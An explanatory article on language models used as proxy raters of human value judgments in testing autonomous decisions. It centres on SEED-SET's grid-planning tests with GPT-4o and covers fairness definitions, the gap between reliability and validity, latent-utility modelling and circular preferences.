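# Language models as proxy raters of human value judgments in testing autonomous decisions

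## What is a proxy rater, and what is it asked to judge?

An automated system can plan how a region distributes its electricity, including where to install small generators, how much to spend on them, and whom to disconnect when demand exceeds supply. Engineers can measure much of the result, such as the cost and whether the voltage holds steady, but they have no instrument for measuring whether the plan is fair. MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* describes how a plan may be cheap and keep voltages stable, yet leave disadvantaged neighbourhoods more vulnerable to outages than richer ones.

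Lim, Román-Palacios and colleagues (2026), in *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally*, used satellite images of night-time light to trace outages across 30 Atlantic storms. A neighbourhood's chance of losing power rose by about 3.5 percentage points for every ten-percentile step up a federal index of minority status and language. On the socioeconomic part of the same index, the relation ran slightly the other way, so the claim that poorer districts lose power more often needs some care. Even with perfect figures, a regulator would know only the size of the gap, and would still have to decide whether it is acceptable and how much everyone should pay to close it.

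A *proxy rater* is a large language model that rates or compares outcomes in place of the person or group whose values are at issue. Some evaluators now use one instead of asking people. A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that responds to written instructions, called the prompt. A proxy rater's prompt contains the user's *stated values*, a written description of what the user cares about and in what order. For example, a user might want to serve rural districts first and, among plans that do this about equally well, choose the cheapest. The prompt also contains *outcome metrics*, the measured results of a decision, such as cost or voltage uniformity. The task is usually a *pairwise comparison*, in which the model judges which of two outcomes is preferable.

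A proxy rater's only information about the grid or the neighbourhoods is therefore the numbers that somebody chose to compute and the names they were given. Those names can mislead. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a proxy rater to test plans for a simulated grid. Its "Fairness" metric measured only how uniform the voltage was, and service to rural and under-served areas came under "Priority".

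### Three goods, two people, four fair answers

There are too many formulas for fairness to simply write one down and skip the rater. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how power engineers handle fairness and found it "inconsistently defined", with five broad notions and ten metrics in common or plausible use.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two people are to share three indivisible goods. The first person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. Each person's payoff is the sum of their own values for the goods they receive, and goods may be left unassigned.

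| First person gets | Second person gets | Payoffs | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | Good 2 | (45, 40) | Envy-free |
| Good 3 | Good 1 | (35, 35) | Equal |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | (45, 65) | Best for the worst-off |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | (80, 40) | Largest total |

A division is *envy-free* if neither person would prefer the other's share, by their own valuation. It is *equitable*, or equal, if both people get the same payoff. The *Rawlsian maximin* division, named after the philosopher John Rawls, gives the worse-off person the highest possible payoff. Here that is 45, and no other division raises the lower payoff above 40. The *utilitarian* division has the largest total payoff, here 120.

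People who hold different notions among these will choose different divisions. The envy-free division leaves good 3 over. Giving it to the second person raises that person's payoff from 40 to 65 and leaves the first person's unchanged, but the first person now envies the second, because the first person values goods 2 and 3 together at 55 and their own share at only 45. Giving good 3 to the first person instead produces the largest total but makes the second person envious. Every way of giving out all three goods leaves somebody envious, so anyone who insists on envy-freeness here has to accept waste. Insisting on equality requires a greater sacrifice, since both people get less at (35, 35) than at (45, 40).

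De Carvalho and colleagues express this sacrifice as a *price of fairness*, the share of the largest possible total that is lost under a fairer scheme. In the example, the loss is about 8% for the division that is best for the worst-off, 29% for the envy-free one and 42% for the equal one. People arguing about whether fairness is worth the loss therefore first need to settle which kind of fairness they mean.

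Work on power cuts uses the same notions. *Fair Division Algorithms for Electricity Distribution* (Baghel, Levit and Segal-Halevi, 2022) scores a schedule of disconnections by the payoff of the worst-off household, by the sum of all payoffs, and by the largest difference between any two households. Someone who has settled on equality still has to say what should be equal. In an example from *Time and Supply Fairness in Electricity Distribution using k-times bin packing* (Baghel, Ravsky and Segal-Halevi, 2026), three households need 1, 2 and 3 units of power and the station can supply 5. If the operator connects them two at a time, each pair for a third of the day, every household has power for two thirds of the day, but their average supply is 0.67, 1.33 and 2 units. If the operator keeps the smallest household on all day and alternates the other two, for 60% and 40% of the day, the averages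 are nearly equal, at 1, 1.2 and 1.2 units, but the hours of power are very unequal.

A computer can calculate any of these measures, but choosing which one to use is a value judgment. Evaluators hope to get that judgment from people or from a proxy for them.

### What a rating ought to match

A rating can be wrong only relative to what it should reproduce, its *target*. There are at least four possible targets, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

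A proxy rater may be asked to apply a stated rule. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 the payoffs of simple two-player games and asked which outcomes satisfied a named principle, such as equality, Rawlsian fairness or the greatest total welfare. If the rule is to favour the worst-off and the model prefers (80, 40) to (45, 65), it has misapplied the rule, because the worse-off player gets 40 instead of 45. It would be wrong even if everyone surveyed agreed with it. This kind of judgment is the easiest to check, because the evaluator can work out the correct answer without asking anyone.

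A proxy rater may instead be asked to predict one person's judgment. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney, given eight facts about each, including dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, and years already spent on the waiting list. A proxy for one participant is wrong whenever it picks the patient that participant would not have chosen, even if most other people would agree with the proxy. It can also be wrong when it follows the person's own stated rule. If a grid manager has written "rural districts first" but would reject a plan that doubles every bill to serve a handful of farms, a proxy that follows the rule and chooses that plan has misjudged the manager.

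People do not always answer the same question the same way, so the kidney experiment repeated six of its comparisons in every session. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) put similar choices to the same people over ten sessions and found enough instability to warn against building AI tools on such answers. Some mismatches between a proxy and the person it represents will therefore come from the person's inconsistency rather than the proxy's error.

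A third possibility is the spread of judgments in a population. Suppose that 60 people in a hundred would give the kidney to patient A and 40 to patient B. A rater that answers "A" every time has sided with the majority and still got the population wrong, since it reports unanimity where there is a split. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found this sort of decisiveness in the models it examined, which rarely deferred where people might hesitate, and recommended showing several plausible answers with their frequencies. The error does most damage in *contested cases*, comparisons on which human raters are substantially divided. (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* drew its own line at 75% agreement, calling a decision controversial below that and uncontroversial above 90%.)

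Finally, the target may be the verdict people would reach on reflection. For example, eight Texas utilities held "deliberative polls" of their customers between 1996 and 1998 (NREL, *Listening to Customers*). A random sample answered a questionnaire, spent a weekend discussing energy policy with one another and with experts, and then answered the same questionnaire again. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999) describe the aim as seeing what public opinion would be if the public knew more and had thought harder. In Houston, the share who wanted the local utility to use more renewable energy rose from 51% to 76% (UT Austin, *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources*, 1998). Participedia reports that participants in the Texas polls also came to attach more importance to pricing electricity so that low-income customers could meet their basic needs.

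A proxy rater that put Houston's support for renewables at 51% would have matched existing opinion exactly but missed considered opinion by 25 points. Considered opinion is also the most expensive target to check, since somebody has to bring people together and hold the discussion. A different briefing or panel of experts might also have changed the participants' views differently.

### Repeatable and wrong

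In measurement theory, *reliability* is how consistently a rater gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. *Validity* is how well a rating measures what people take it to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) connects poor reliability with random error, which scatters answers from one run to the next, and poor validity with systematic error, which pushes answers the same way every time. An evaluator can reduce random error by asking repeatedly and averaging the answers, but averaging leaves systematic error in place and makes the wrong answer look more certain.

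A rater can be perfectly reliable and still be no more accurate than a coin flip. For example, a rater might be given ten pairs of grid plans. In each pair, one plan serves the poorer districts better, and the stated values make that the deciding consideration. The better plan comes first in five pairs and second in the other five. A rater that always picks the first plan will give the same ten answers every time, but only five of them will be right.

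An evaluator can catch that fault by swapping the order of the plans, but swapping won't reveal a rater that always chooses the cheaper plan, whatever the prompt contains about poorer districts. If the cheaper plan is also the better one for those districts in eight of the ten pairs, this rater scores eight out of ten and chooses the same plans on every run, in either order. Its two mistakes are on the pairs where cost and need conflict, which are the only pairs that required a judgment about values.

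The cruder fault does occur in practice. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested language models that judge which of two texts is better. Two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 out of 1 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs but markedly favoured one position. Every pair was shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 percentage points. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash are both small or cheap models from 2025, and several stronger models in the study were off by less than one point.

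Testing for validity requires a second source of answers. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two automated judges rate each of 300 responses three times to measure the judges' consistency, then compared their ratings with those of nine human annotators to test validity. (The title uses "reliability" in a wider sense than the one here.) Fairness has to be defined before ratings of it can be tested. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow from political science the distinction between a *background concept*, which includes all the meanings people attach to a word, and a *systematized concept*, the precise version a researcher adopts. "Fairness" is a background concept. A rating of fairness is neither valid nor invalid until someone has narrowed the concept to, say, the payoff of the worst-off household, and has specified whose judgment counts.

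### Where the practice came from, and the case for it

Language models were first used as proxy raters to judge text. Scoring summaries or chatbot answers by hand is slow, and early studies found that models' scores correlated to some degree with human ones. Norman and colleagues trace the now standard practice to work by Zheng and colleagues in 2023. In the same year, Kwon and colleagues trained another system using a model's yes-or-no verdicts on whether behaviour met a user's description. Social scientists were also testing models as stand-ins for survey respondents and experimental subjects. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, placed a model between a bidder and an auction and reached approximately efficient results with up to five times fewer questions than an older method, though other language models played the bidders.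 Parashar and colleagues cite this work as the precedent for their proxy, but the auction proxy keeps questioning its bidder and revising its estimate of the bidder's preferences, whereas the grid proxy works from a description written beforehand. More recently, *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) examined teams of model agents that each represent a stakeholder in running a hospital or clinic, and warned that the agents may converge, erasing the differences in priorities that justified having a team.

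The reasons for using a model are mostly practical. Parashar and colleagues point out that human experts cost money and can make only a limited number of comparisons, and that unbiased experts are hard to find, especially in little-studied fields. Parashar added in the MIT News article that a person who has looked at hundreds or thousands of scenarios gets tired and becomes inconsistent. Comparing every pair among 50 plans takes 1,225 judgments, or about ten hours for one person at half a minute each. A test that chooses each scenario based on the previous answer also needs a rater available throughout.

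Of these reasons, cost and speed justify collecting more ratings but have no bearing on whether the ratings are good. Chehbouni and colleagues collect many such claims from the literature and argue that enthusiasm for model raters has grown faster than the work of checking them. A model does not tire, which is a real advantage for reliability. The argument that experts are scarce seems the weakest, because the experts on what rural customers value are the customers themselves, and there are plenty of them. A model that replaces a biased expert also has leanings from its own training, and their size on a given question is unknown until someone compares the model's answers with people's.

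## How does a model turn stated values into a ranking?

SEED-SET, introduced above as a test of plans for a simulated grid, is probably the most fully described case of a proxy rater judging an automated system's decisions. Parashar and colleagues, of MIT and the defence company Saab, presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Simulations take time and nobody can try every case, so SEED-SET chooses which tests to run. It is meant to use a limited number of simulations on the cases that matter most to a particular user.

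The language model never produces a ranking itself. It answers a long series of questions about two outcomes at a time, and a statistical program infers the ranking from the answers. One round of the larger grid test goes as follows:

1. The program proposes two plans. Each plan lists which of 20 sites get a small generator or battery, and sets a limit at each site on reactive power, which supports the voltage without delivering usable energy.
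2. A simulator calculates how the network would behave under each plan.
3. The program computes four outcome metrics for each plan.
4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, receives both sets of metrics along with the user's stated values, and answers "1" or "2".
5. The program updates its estimates of how the grid behaves and what the user prefers, and uses them to pick the next two plans.

Ten comparisons between randomly chosen plans get the process started.

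Parashar and colleagues describe their problem as testing a "black-box" autonomous system, whose behaviour stays fixed while the scenario around it changes. The grid test does not quite fit that description, because the plan itself changes from round to round and the consequences come from a standard power-flow calculation. The search therefore finds plans that score well with the rater, not cases where an automated planner makes bad ones.

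### What goes into the prompt

The grid prompt first gives GPT-4o its task, which is to compare two ways of installing generators on a standard 30-bus test network (a bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect) and decide which is preferable under a user's criterion. It then lists the four metrics, Fairness, Cost, Priority and Resilience, with a one-sentence explanation of each and a note on whether higher or lower is better. Finally, it presents each outcome as a list of four numbers.

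The user says that Priority, the measure of service to rural and under-served areas, matters most. If the two plans' Priority scores are within 0.5 of each other, the user prefers the cheaper plan. The user has no interest in Resilience or Fairness, so neither affects the ranking, even though Fairness is the only metric with an ethical name.

Suppose plan 1 has a Priority of 3.0 and a Cost of 4.0, while plan 2 has a Priority of 2.7 and a Cost of 2.5. The gap in Priority is only 0.3, so plan 2 ranks first because its Cost is lower. If plan 2's Priority were 2.4, the gap would be 0.6 and plan 1 would rank first despite its higher Cost.

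The prompt ends with an instruction for GPT-4o to give its number first and then, in a new paragraph, justify the choice by referring to the criterion and the figures. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so a justification after the number cannot have improved the choice. It may still help a reader spot an arithmetic error.

A few lines of code could apply this criterion without error, so it doesn't require a language model. Parashar and colleagues want the model for values that nobody can write down as a formula, and their prompt for a firefighting drone is looser. It asks for scenarios with a high risk of fire spreading and high damage from the chemical retardant, but gives no rule for ranking a pair in which one scenario is worse on spread and the other on chemicals. GPT-4o then has to supply a trade-off that the user never stated. Any proxy rater will supply part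 of the answer itself unless the stated values are exact, in which case ordinary code can replace it.

### From answers to a latent utility

A list of ones and twos is not yet a ranking, and the program will never compare most of the possible pairs. To fill the gaps it assumes that each outcome has a *latent utility*, an unobserved number that is higher for outcomes the user prefers. The rater's answers depend on these numbers, but with some noise. If u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the two outcomes, then

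Probability of answering "1" = Φ( (u₁ − u₂) / (√2 × λ) )

This is the *probit* formula, which Parashar and colleagues take from 2005 work by Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and λ is the amount of noise. The √2 makes sense if the rater misjudges each outcome separately by a random amount of typical size λ, because the error in the difference between two outcomes is then √2 times as large.

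If the utilities differ by 1 and λ is 1, the value inside the brackets is about 0.71 and the rater picks the better outcome 76% of the time. A difference of 2 raises that to 92%, and equal utilities give 50%. If the difference is 1 but the noise doubles, the rate falls from 76% to 64%.

Given the rater's answers, the program looks for utilities that would make those answers likely under the formula, while keeping the utilities of similar outcomes close together. It can then rank plans that the rater has never compared. The program also estimates λ from the data, so an erratic rater gets a large λ and each of its answers counts for less.

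The formula uses only the differences between utilities. Adding 10 to every plan's utility would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero and no score that marks a plan as acceptable. The user might still refuse to carry out the top-ranked plan.

The formula also models every mistake as random and more likely when two outcomes are nearly equal, so the program will fit a systematic error as if it were a preference. If GPT-4o regularly mistook higher costs for better ones, the estimated utility would rise with cost, and λ might stay small.

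There is a further problem with the grid criterion, which shows up with three plans:

| Plan | Priority | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3 |
| B | 2.6 | 2 |
| C | 2.2 | 1 |

B beats A because their Priority scores are within 0.5 and B is cheaper. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because their Priority scores differ by 0.8. No latent utility can rank B above A, C above B and A above C, so the program would treat the contradiction as noise even if the rater had followed the user's instructions perfectly. How often this happens depends on how many plans have similar Priority scores. It may do little harm in a search for the best plan, but a user who wants the threshold applied cannot be sure that the fitted ranking follows it.

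### Two Gaussian processes

The program's estimates come from *Gaussian processes*. A Gaussian process predicts a quantity from a limited number of measurements and gives each prediction a margin of error. Suppose an engineer has simulated a plan with four generators that costs 10 and a similar plan with eight that costs 18. A similar plan with six will probably cost about 14, with a small margin of error. The margin is much wider for a plan with 20 generators because it is far from anything measured. A Gaussian process can make such estimates with many inputs at once. Its main assumption is that similar inputs have similar outputs.

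The version in SEED-SET assumes that this similarity fades with distance at the same rate everywhere. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that this can be too restrictive for a system that behaves differently in different conditions. An example would be a network that runs smoothly until one line overloads.

An exact Gaussian process slows down as data accumulate, because the work grows with the cube of the number of measurements. SEED-SET uses a *variational* approximation, which summarises the data through a smaller set of reference points. For 1,000 measurements, the exact method takes on the order of a billion steps, while the approximation takes about 2.5 million with 50 reference points. Parashar and colleagues put the approximation's practical limit at tens of thousands of measurements.

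SEED-SET uses two Gaussian processes. The *objective* one predicts the metrics from the plan and learns from the simulator's figures. The *subjective* one predicts the latent utility from the metrics and learns from GPT-4o's answers.

Splitting the problem is more complex than using a single model to go straight from plan to utility, but it reduces what must be learned from GPT-4o's few answers. For the larger grid, a single model would have to learn how utility depends on the 40 numbers in a plan, from comparisons that each yield only a "1" or a "2". With the split, those answers are needed only to learn how utility depends on four metrics, and the simulator links the 40 numbers to those metrics by returning four figures for every plan. Parashar and colleagues add that the split matches how people judge. A resident has opinions about cost and service to rural areas, but hardly any about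 the reactive power limit at site 14.

Nothing outside the four metrics can affect the ranking. Two plans with identical figures get the same utility even if one leaves a hospital exposed. Parashar and colleagues assume that the list of relevant metrics is complete before testing starts, and they accept that the results may be inaccurate if it isn't. They also assume that users report their values truthfully and that those values stay the same throughout. The kidney-allocation experiments give some reason to doubt that values are this stable.

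### Picking the next test

Before each round, the program scores possible plans and proposes the pair with the highest score. The score is the sum of three terms:

Score = information about the metrics + information about the utility + expected utility

"Information" here means the expected reduction in the program's uncertainty. A plan provides the most information about the metrics when it is unlike any that the simulator has already run. *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, an explainer on Parashar's website, gives a formula for this term. Each metric contributes ½ log(1 + σ²/η²), where σ is the prediction's uncertainty and η is the measurement noise. The contribution is 0.35 when σ equals η but only 0.005 when σ is a tenth of η, so testing more plans in a region where predictions are already that certain adds almost no information.

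The information about the utility is greatest for outcomes where the user's preference is most uncertain. Once GPT-4o has repeatedly chosen better rural service over lower cost, another lopsided comparison of that kind adds little information, and a close one adds more. Expected utility, the remaining term, is higher for plans that the program predicts the user would prefer. Since nobody has yet simulated the plans under consideration, the program calculates both utility terms from predicted metrics, averaging over the uncertainty in those predictions.

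Parashar and colleagues removed parts of the rule in the firefighting test to see what each contributes. A version based only on expected utility did better than one based only on information, and the full rule did best. They describe its advantage over the utility-only version as incremental, so most of the gain in that test seems to come from moving towards what the rater prefers.

The meaning of "preferred" changes between tests. In the grid test, GPT-4o picks plans that serve the user's priorities. In the firefighting test, the prompt defines the preferred scenario as the more difficult one, with more damage, and the routing prompt also favours worse outcomes. The scoring rule has no term that rewards low utility, although MIT News describes SEED-SET as finding both cases where a system matches human values and cases where it falls short. The two information terms may lead the search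 to some bad outcomes, but a user who mainly wants to find failures has to write a prompt that defines failures as preferred.

### What the tests found

Parashar and colleagues ran SEED-SET on power grids, a firefighting drone and a route planner. They used GPT-4o as the rater and repeated each experiment from five different random starting points (seeds).

| Test | Numbers that define a scenario | What the rater should prefer | Preference score |
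|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bus grid | 10 | High Priority, then low Cost | Priority − ½ × Cost |
| 30-bus grid | 40 | High Priority, then low Cost | Priority − ½ × Cost |
| Firefighting drone | 30, of which 9 have any effect | High chemical damage and high risk of spread | Chemical damage + spread |
| Route planning | 4 | High cost and a long route | Cost + length |

The 20 yes-or-no decisions in the larger grid allow more than a million combinations, not counting the settings for the 20 reactive power limits. In the drone test, some of the scenario's numbers set the locations of a museum, a gas station, food courts and houses, and the density of the trees. The other 21 numbers are decoys that make the search harder. The simulated drone flies a fixed circle and decides at each building whether to spray retardant or keep looking. The route planner's scenario consists of a starting point and a destination,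 and its "cost" rises when the route passes near schools or crowds of pedestrians.

The *preference score* in the last column comes from a hand-written formula and stands in for the user's true preference, which nobody can observe. The formula is similar to the rule in the grid prompt, but not identical. Parashar and colleagues don't give GPT-4o the score, but use it afterwards to judge how good the chosen scenarios were.

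The SEED-SET paper compares its method with several other ways of choosing tests. One picks scenarios at random. Another uses a single Gaussian process to map scenarios to utility. Two more learn a boundary, one straight and one curved, between scenarios the rater prefers and those it rejects. On the smaller grid, the paper also tests four variants of an existing method that learns preferences and runs experiments in separate stages.

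SEED-SET reached the highest preference scores in every test. The single Gaussian process beat random choice on the 5-bus grid but failed on the 30-bus grid, which had four times as many inputs. In the routing test it settled on a local optimum. Since the single model is SEED-SET without the split, these results are the best evidence that the split helps. The two boundary-learning methods failed on both grids, but that comparison is less informative because they were designed to predict preferences accurately rather than to find the most preferred cases. The closest rival, a staged variant that also updates both of its models after every round, followed a similar course but finished with lower scores.

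In the paper, the method found up to twice as many "optimal" test cases as the alternatives, and its coverage was 1.25 times theirs. MIT News reported "more than twice", which is a stronger claim than "up to twice". According to the explainer, a case is optimal if its preference score is in the top tenth. Coverage measures how widely the chosen scenarios spread across the space of possible ones.

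Both figures measure the efficiency of the search. They also give some evidence about the rater, because a program guided by random answers would not have moved towards high preference scores, so GPT-4o's choices must have followed the intended criterion at least roughly. But Parashar and colleagues wrote both the criterion and the formula, so agreement between the two involves no outside user. A high score also doesn't always indicate a bad decision. In the drone test, the risk of spread depends only on how close together the buildings stand, so a crowded layout gets a high spread score however well the drone behaves.

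### Two users of the same grid

If stated values steer the search, different values should lead to different plans. Parashar and colleagues tested this on the 30-bus grid with two imaginary users. Stakeholder A cares mainly about high Priority, and Stakeholder B mainly about low Cost. The best plan for A served under-served areas well and was expensive, while the best plan for B was cheap and served them poorly. Parashar told MIT News that the scenarios "changed drastically" as the preferences shifted. A test with four stakeholder groups showed a similar shift.

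The experiment rules out one serious fault, which is that the rater ignored the prompt and always chose the cheaper plan. Such a rater would have produced the same kind of plan for both users, but Stakeholder A's plan was expensive. The test was easy, however, because each user cared mainly about one metric, and sorting the plans by that metric would have given a similar result. Cases are harder when a user cares about several things and their order of importance depends on the circumstances, because a formula cannot then replace the rater.

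### No human raters

No person rated any of these outcomes, and Parashar and colleagues state that their work involved neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects. They ran one test against records of real travellers' choices, but GPT-4o made the comparisons there too. MIT News reported that the team still needed to run a user study to see whether the scenarios help with real decisions. No such study appears to have been published by early December 2026. Parashar and colleagues promise the code on their project page but have not yet provided it there, which makes it harder for anyone else to run such a study.

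Even that study would not show whether GPT-4o's choices matched those of the rural customers whose interests it was supposed to represent, since engineers might find the scenarios useful even if they didn't. Only the customers' own answers to the same pairs would settle that. The software should allow this because, according to the explainer, a survey of people could replace the model without changing the rest of the process.

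### Other ways to divide the work

Other recent systems also use a language model to apply values to decisions, but they give it a different share of the job.

*LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the method most similar to SEED-SET. The model writes questions for a decision maker, who answers in ordinary language after each round of experiments. The model then converts everything the person has written so far into pairwise comparisons, and a Gaussian process with the same probit formula estimates the utility. One remark, such as "anything above this cost is useless to me", can settle dozens of pairs at once. Kobalczyk and colleagues defined the true utilities in advance, so they could check the labels' accuracy, which improved as feedback accumulated. In SEED-SET, the description of the user's values stays fixed, so a grid manager who strongly objects to the first few winning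 plans cannot tell the program why.

*LILO* also differs from SEED-SET by using a single Gaussian process that maps an experiment's settings directly to the utility. This allows outcomes to be text or images as well as short lists of numbers. The two papers tested different problems, so it is unclear whether the single model's failure on the 30-bus grid would carry over. *LILO* can get many comparisons from each human answer, which may make up for what it loses by not splitting the problem.

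Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan at ETH Zürich ask the model to judge actions before anyone knows their results. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (2025), GPT-4o-mini divides a total belief of 1 among the available actions from each of five moral outlooks: consequentialist, deontological (based on duties and rules), virtue-based, caring and social-justice. A formula then merges the five sets of beliefs into a reward for training another system. In one test, a robot crosses a room to fetch milk and should avoid waking babies. The model sometimes wrote that a baby was asleep to the right and that going right conflicted with its moral aims, but still chose to go right because the milk was in that direction, although going up would have brought the robot just as close. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to weak spatial reasoning and report that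 the larger GPT-4o did better. SEED-SET avoids this error by running the simulation first, so the model only judges results.

The merging formula that Dubey and colleagues use comes from engineering, where it combines readings from several sensors and gives less weight to a sensor that disagrees with the others. This makes sense for thermometers, because one that disagrees with the rest is probably broken, but it is much less obvious that a moral outlook deserves less weight for being in the minority.

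SEED-SET requires a choice even between outcomes that are practically equal, while *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) allows near-ties. A model scores the record of an agent's actions against a checklist for each of two competing values, and totals within 0.5 of each other count as a near-tie. People also scored a sample of 100 records, and the model gave the same mark as they did on 91.8% of the checklist items. When they differed, the model most often gave full credit for something that people considered only partly done.

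*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reverses SEED-SET's division of labour. Its simulated household agent has a persona made up of numerical weights on seven values, such as achievement, pleasure and care for the home. GPT-5, in its "thinking" mode, reads a record of what the agent did and scores it from 0 to 10 on each value, with instructions to disregard the persona. A fixed formula multiplies each score by the persona's weight for that value and adds the results. With weights of 0.8 on achievement and 0.2 on pleasure, a day that scores 7 and 2 gets a total of 6.0, and a day that scores 4 and 9 gets 5.0. In a small check, 13 participants chose between pairs of these records, and their choices correlated strongly with the model's scores.

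In SEED-SET, a simulator takes the measurements and a language model applies the user's values to them. Zhang and colleagues instead use a language model to measure and a weighted sum to apply the values. Their model can still misjudge how much a tidy kitchen contributes to care for the home, but it cannot misapply the persona's weights. However, the user must express every value as a weight, and a weighted sum cannot reproduce the grid user's rule that Cost decides only when two plans are within 0.5 on Priority. SEED-SET lets the user state that rule in plain words, but relies on GPT-4o to follow it.

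## Does the model apply the values it was given?

A proxy rater is *obedient* if it makes the choices implied by the values it was given, even if few people share those values. Testing whether a rater agrees with people cannot establish obedience, because the rater might ignore the values it was given, follow habits from its training that most people share, and so still match the majority.

The values in SEED-SET's grid test are an exact rule, which should make it easy to check whether the model applies them, but the rule is less straightforward than it looks.

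### A rule and a score that disagree

Under the grid user's rule, the plan with the higher Priority wins, unless the two plans' Priority values are within 0.5 of each other, in which case the one with the lower Cost wins. Parashar and colleagues grade the results with a preference score equal to Priority minus half of Cost.

Suppose plan A has a Priority of 3.0 and a Cost of 4, while plan B has a Priority of 2.4 and a Cost of 1. The gap in Priority is 0.6, so A wins under the rule. But A's preference score is only 1.0 and B's is 1.9, so B wins on the score. Comparing A with other plans shows that the rule and the score can also disagree in the opposite direction:

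| Plan compared with A | Its score (A scores 1.0) | Winner by the rule | Winner by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority 2.4, Cost 1 | 1.9 | A | The cheaper plan |
| Priority 2.6, Cost 3.8 | 0.7 | The cheaper plan | A |
| Priority 2.4, Cost 3.5 | 0.65 | A | A |
| Priority 2.6, Cost 2 | 1.6 | The cheaper plan | The cheaper plan |

In the score, one unit of Priority is worth two units of Cost, but the rule has no fixed exchange rate. Once the gap in Priority exceeds 0.5, the user chooses the plan with the better Priority whatever its Cost, so A would still beat B if A's Cost were 1,000. Below 0.5, the user will give up some Priority for any reduction in Cost, however small.

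A rater that used the score formula would therefore get better marks than one that did exactly what the prompt asked. The size of the advantage depends on how often the search produces pairs like those in the top two rows, which Parashar and colleagues don't report. An appendix to their paper describes the user's preferences in yet another way, as a hidden utility with "nonlinear trade-offs among the four objectives", but the prompt tells GPT-4o to disregard two of the four, and the score is linear. The rising scores in the grid tests are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o followed the prompt, since a rater with only a rough sense that service is good and spending is bad could have produced them.

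### Perfect obedience can go in a circle

Under the grid rule, choices among the three plans compared earlier (Priority scores of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.2, with falling costs) form a cycle, so no latent utility fits them. The mid-priced plan beats the expensive one, the cheap plan beats the mid-priced one, and the expensive plan beats the cheap one.

If SEED-SET's program had only these three answers to learn from, its best fit would give the three plans equal utility and predict a 50% chance of either plan being chosen in each comparison. It would make the same predictions for a rater that answered at random, even though this rater followed its instructions perfectly.

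Such circles arise only when the plans with lower Priority are also cheaper. These plans matter most, because the user can discard any plan that is both worse for rural areas and more expensive than another. Suppose Priority and Cost fall together across the remaining plans, with each step in Priority smaller than 0.5 and a total range of more than 0.5. Every plan except the cheapest then loses to the next cheaper one, and the cheapest loses to any plan whose Priority is more than 0.5 higher, so the user's rule has no best plan. SEED-SET will still select one, because some plan always has the highest estimated utility, but the choice will depend partly on how the program reconciles the contradictions.

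Tversky (1969) described this kind of rule in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. In his example, an employer chooses the more intelligent of two job applicants unless their IQ scores are within 3 points, in which case the employer chooses the more experienced one. Tversky called this rule a *lexicographic semiorder* and showed that it can produce circular choices. Circular choices don't fit on a utility scale, which requires *transitive* preferences, meaning that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z must also prefer x to z.

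Tversky also tried to produce such circular preferences in the laboratory, using five gambles that ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. Eight students who had shown signs of the pattern in a trial session chose between the gambles in five weekly sessions. Six of the eight had circular preferences. One student picked the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but in only 15% of choices between the two extremes.

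Later researchers have questioned how common such behaviour is. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and argued that unambiguous evidence was lacking. In *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor report that early replications supported Tversky but more recent research cast doubt on the evidence. This dispute is about how people behave, so it doesn't affect the grid prompt, whose circles follow from arithmetic.

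When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive. A grid manager might well react the same way, and may have meant something slightly different from what the prompt contains. For example, the manager could find the highest Priority that any plan achieves, keep every plan within 0.5 of it, and choose the cheapest of those. This rule selects the mid-priced plan and cannot produce circular preferences. However, it requires the whole list of plans, and a proxy rater sees only two at a time. Turning the user's wish into pairwise comparisons may therefore have already changed it.

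### The TrueSkill check

Parashar and colleagues checked whether their preference score reflects GPT-4o's choices. They used TrueSkill, which rates video-game players from their wins and losses, and treated each plan as a player. For every search method and random starting point, they sampled the plans the method had tried and matched each sampled plan against every other. A language model picked the winner of each match in the same way as in the main test. On both grids, the resulting ratings roughly followed the preference scores as the search went on.

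This check has the advantage of not assuming any formula for the model's preferences. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that it is very resource-intensive and that ratings from different methods or starting points can't be compared directly.

The TrueSkill check cannot show that GPT-4o follows the user's rule, because a language model decides every match. Suppose GPT-4o misread the rule and always chose the plan with the higher Priority, whatever the cost. Plans with high Priority would win their matches and get high ratings, and the ratings would not reveal the mistake. The check gives some evidence that the preference score summarises what GPT-4o prefers, but not that GPT-4o prefers what the user asked for. TrueSkill also estimates a single skill for each plan, so, like a latent utility, it can't represent circular preferences.

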